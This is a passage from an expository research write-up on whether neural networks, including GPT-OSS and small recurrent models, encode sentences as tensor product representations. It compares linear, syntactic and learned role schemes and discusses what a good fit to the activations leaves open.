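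These experiments withheld pairs from the TPR but not from the network. "Scientist" certainly appeared as a subject many times in GPT-OSS's training data. The result therefore shows that the network's activations have a systematic structure, but not that it would handle a combination missing from its training data. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may organise the vectors only for combinations that appear in the training data, which would explain how a network could have compositional activations and still fail on "hedgehog" as an object in COGS.

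### How can linear and syntactic roles both win?

The full stop seems to store linear order, whereas the edits to GPT-OSS depend on syntax. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Full stop after a varied sentence | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | One token, five layers | Every input token that varies, all layers |
| Instruction to the model | None | Transform the sentence |
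| What uses the substitutes | A separately trained reader | GPT-OSS itself |
| Best-fitting roles | Linear, by a wide margin | Syntactic, by a small margin |

The results are therefore compatible. The activations of the words may contain the syntax while the activation of the full stop records the string, a possibility McCoy and colleagues mention. Alternatively, GPT-OSS may represent more syntax when an instruction requires it. An activation could also contain both kinds of information, with different computations using each. A 2019 study by Jawahar and others, cited by Soulos and colleagues, suggests that the choice of token or model matters too. In that study, tree positions fitted BERT's summary token better than left-to-right or right-to-left positions did.

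These results count against the idea that every network, or every token, uses one fixed structure, but they are weaker evidence that a single network changes its structure to suit the task. The small networks each learned only one task. For GPT-OSS, the researchers designed different roles for arithmetic, logic, programs and language, but used essentially the same syntactic roles for all three language tasks. They also assumed the same roles at every layer, so the results give little evidence about whether the structure changes between layers. A more direct test would be to give GPT-OSS the same sentence after different instructions, such as "make this passive" and "repeat this backwards", and compare linear and syntactic roles on the same tokens.

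### Are the task-specific roles nested?

DISCOVER treats roles as labelled slots, each with its own vector, even though the researchers used a tree to name them. For example, "adjective modifying the object of the prepositional phrase that modifies the subject noun" is a single label. The method doesn't build its vector from parts for "adjective", "prepositional phrase" and "subject", and nothing requires the result to resemble the vector for "adjective modifying the subject noun".

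TPRs can also represent real nesting. The flat and nested versions of "second blue ball" would be:

- Labelled slots: f_second ⊗ r_ordinal + f_blue ⊗ r_colour + f_ball ⊗ r_shape
- Nested tree: f_second ⊗ r_left + (f_blue ⊗ r_left + f_ball ⊗ r_right) ⊗ r_right

In the nested version, "blue ball" has its own TPR, which fills a role in a larger one, and both levels use the same roles, r_left and r_right. The two levels produce tables of different sizes, so one has to store them separately before applying W. McCoy and colleagues leave recursive roles of this kind to future work.

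If roles are labelled slots, a phrase nested more deeply than any in the fitting data has no role vector, whereas recursive roles allow one to be calculated from its parts. Withholding all phrases at certain depths would therefore test for nesting much more directly than withholding only filler-role pairs.

In the GPT-OSS experiments, the flat version replaces each activation with a sum. Each term depends on one word and its role, so there is no term for the combination "blue ball". GPT-OSS could do its tasks almost as well with these substitutes as without them. This is some evidence that if GPT-OSS normally builds merged units while reading the input, it can mostly do without them, perhaps by combining the words later, as it writes the answer.

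Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves. One version of their probe gave each of the 64 squares its own role vector. Another built each square's role by multiplying a vector for its row by a vector for its column. Both versions recovered the board state almost perfectly, and edits based on either changed the model's predicted legal moves as intended. The example shows that roles with internal structure are practical, although a row and a column aren't nested phrases. It also shows that two different role schemes can fit the same activations about equally well.

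### What a good fit leaves open

A richer role scheme can reproduce a simpler one. If a network stored only left-to-right positions, bidirectional roles would still fit it perfectly, because the TPR could use the same vector for all roles with the same position from the left. A scheme that fits well may therefore make distinctions that the network doesn't. Finding the network's own scheme would require merging roles until the fit got worse, which McCoy and colleagues did not attempt. Several other proposals for storing structures in vectors are also special cases of the formula with W and b, so a good fit doesn't show that the network uses a TPR in the narrow sense.

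DISCOVER also doesn't show how a network computes its activations, and the network need not calculate any tensor products to do so. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) studies this question in small transformers that are given one example of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and have to complete another. It found attention heads that represent whether a token has role A or B regardless of which token it is, followed by a step that selects the right token for the answer. The task is similar to one that Yang, Campbell and colleagues used in 2025 to identify symbolic mechanisms in pretrained language models. The roles A and B are flat labels, with no nesting.

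Finally, this comparison can only test role schemes that someone has thought of. If a network used a different structure, all the candidates would fit badly, as happened with the bidirectional recurrent network.

### Learning the roles

Soulos and colleagues removed this last limit with a method called ROLE. The researcher supplies 50 roles that have no meaning at first. A small LSTM reads the input and computes how strongly to assign each role to each word, while a penalty pushes the assignment towards a single role per word. The method learns these assignments together with the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b.

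A recurrent network got 98.5% of ordinary SCAN commands right. Replacing its activations with approximations built from learned roles preserved 94.8% of its outputs. None of the six hand-made role schemes, which included tree positions, preserved more than 44%. A researcher who had tested only those schemes could have concluded that the network had no compositional structure.

The learned roles were interpretable. One appeared only with the word "and", and another only in commands containing "after". Most of the others marked positions within a subcommand. For example, in "jump left after walk twice", the last word before "after" always got one role and the last word of the command always got another. This is close to a pair of unnested chunks with numbered positions inside them, although ROLE was free to find other schemes. A set of hand-written rules predicted every role correctly for 98.7%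 of the test commands.

ROLE was less informative about four older sentence encoders. The roles it learned usually fitted the encoders better than hand-made roles did, but a bag of words came fairly close for three of the four, so Soulos and colleagues found no clear evidence of compositional structure. They did not apply ROLE to transformers, because it needs a single vector for each input.

The later DISCOVER experiments show that this obstacle can be avoided by using the full stop or by fitting every token. But nobody seems to have learned role schemes from a large language model yet. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) presented this only as a plan. McCoy and colleagues deliberately used only hand-made roles, as did Zhang and McCoy. The Othello probes learned the role vectors, but the researchers had specified squares as the roles and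 colours as the fillers.

The nearest recent work is *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), which divides a model's activations into subspaces without using labels. Many of these subspaces are interpretable, though the division is still too coarse in places. The method doesn't assign roles to words, and it isn't yet known whether its subspaces correspond to roles.

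Learning the roles would not by itself show whether they are nested. ROLE chooses from a list of separate labels, so it can reveal roles that nobody had thought of, but not that one role consists of others. For language models, researchers would need a version that can build roles from parts, and they would need to compare it with an equally flexible flat version on phrases nested more deeply than those used for fitting.
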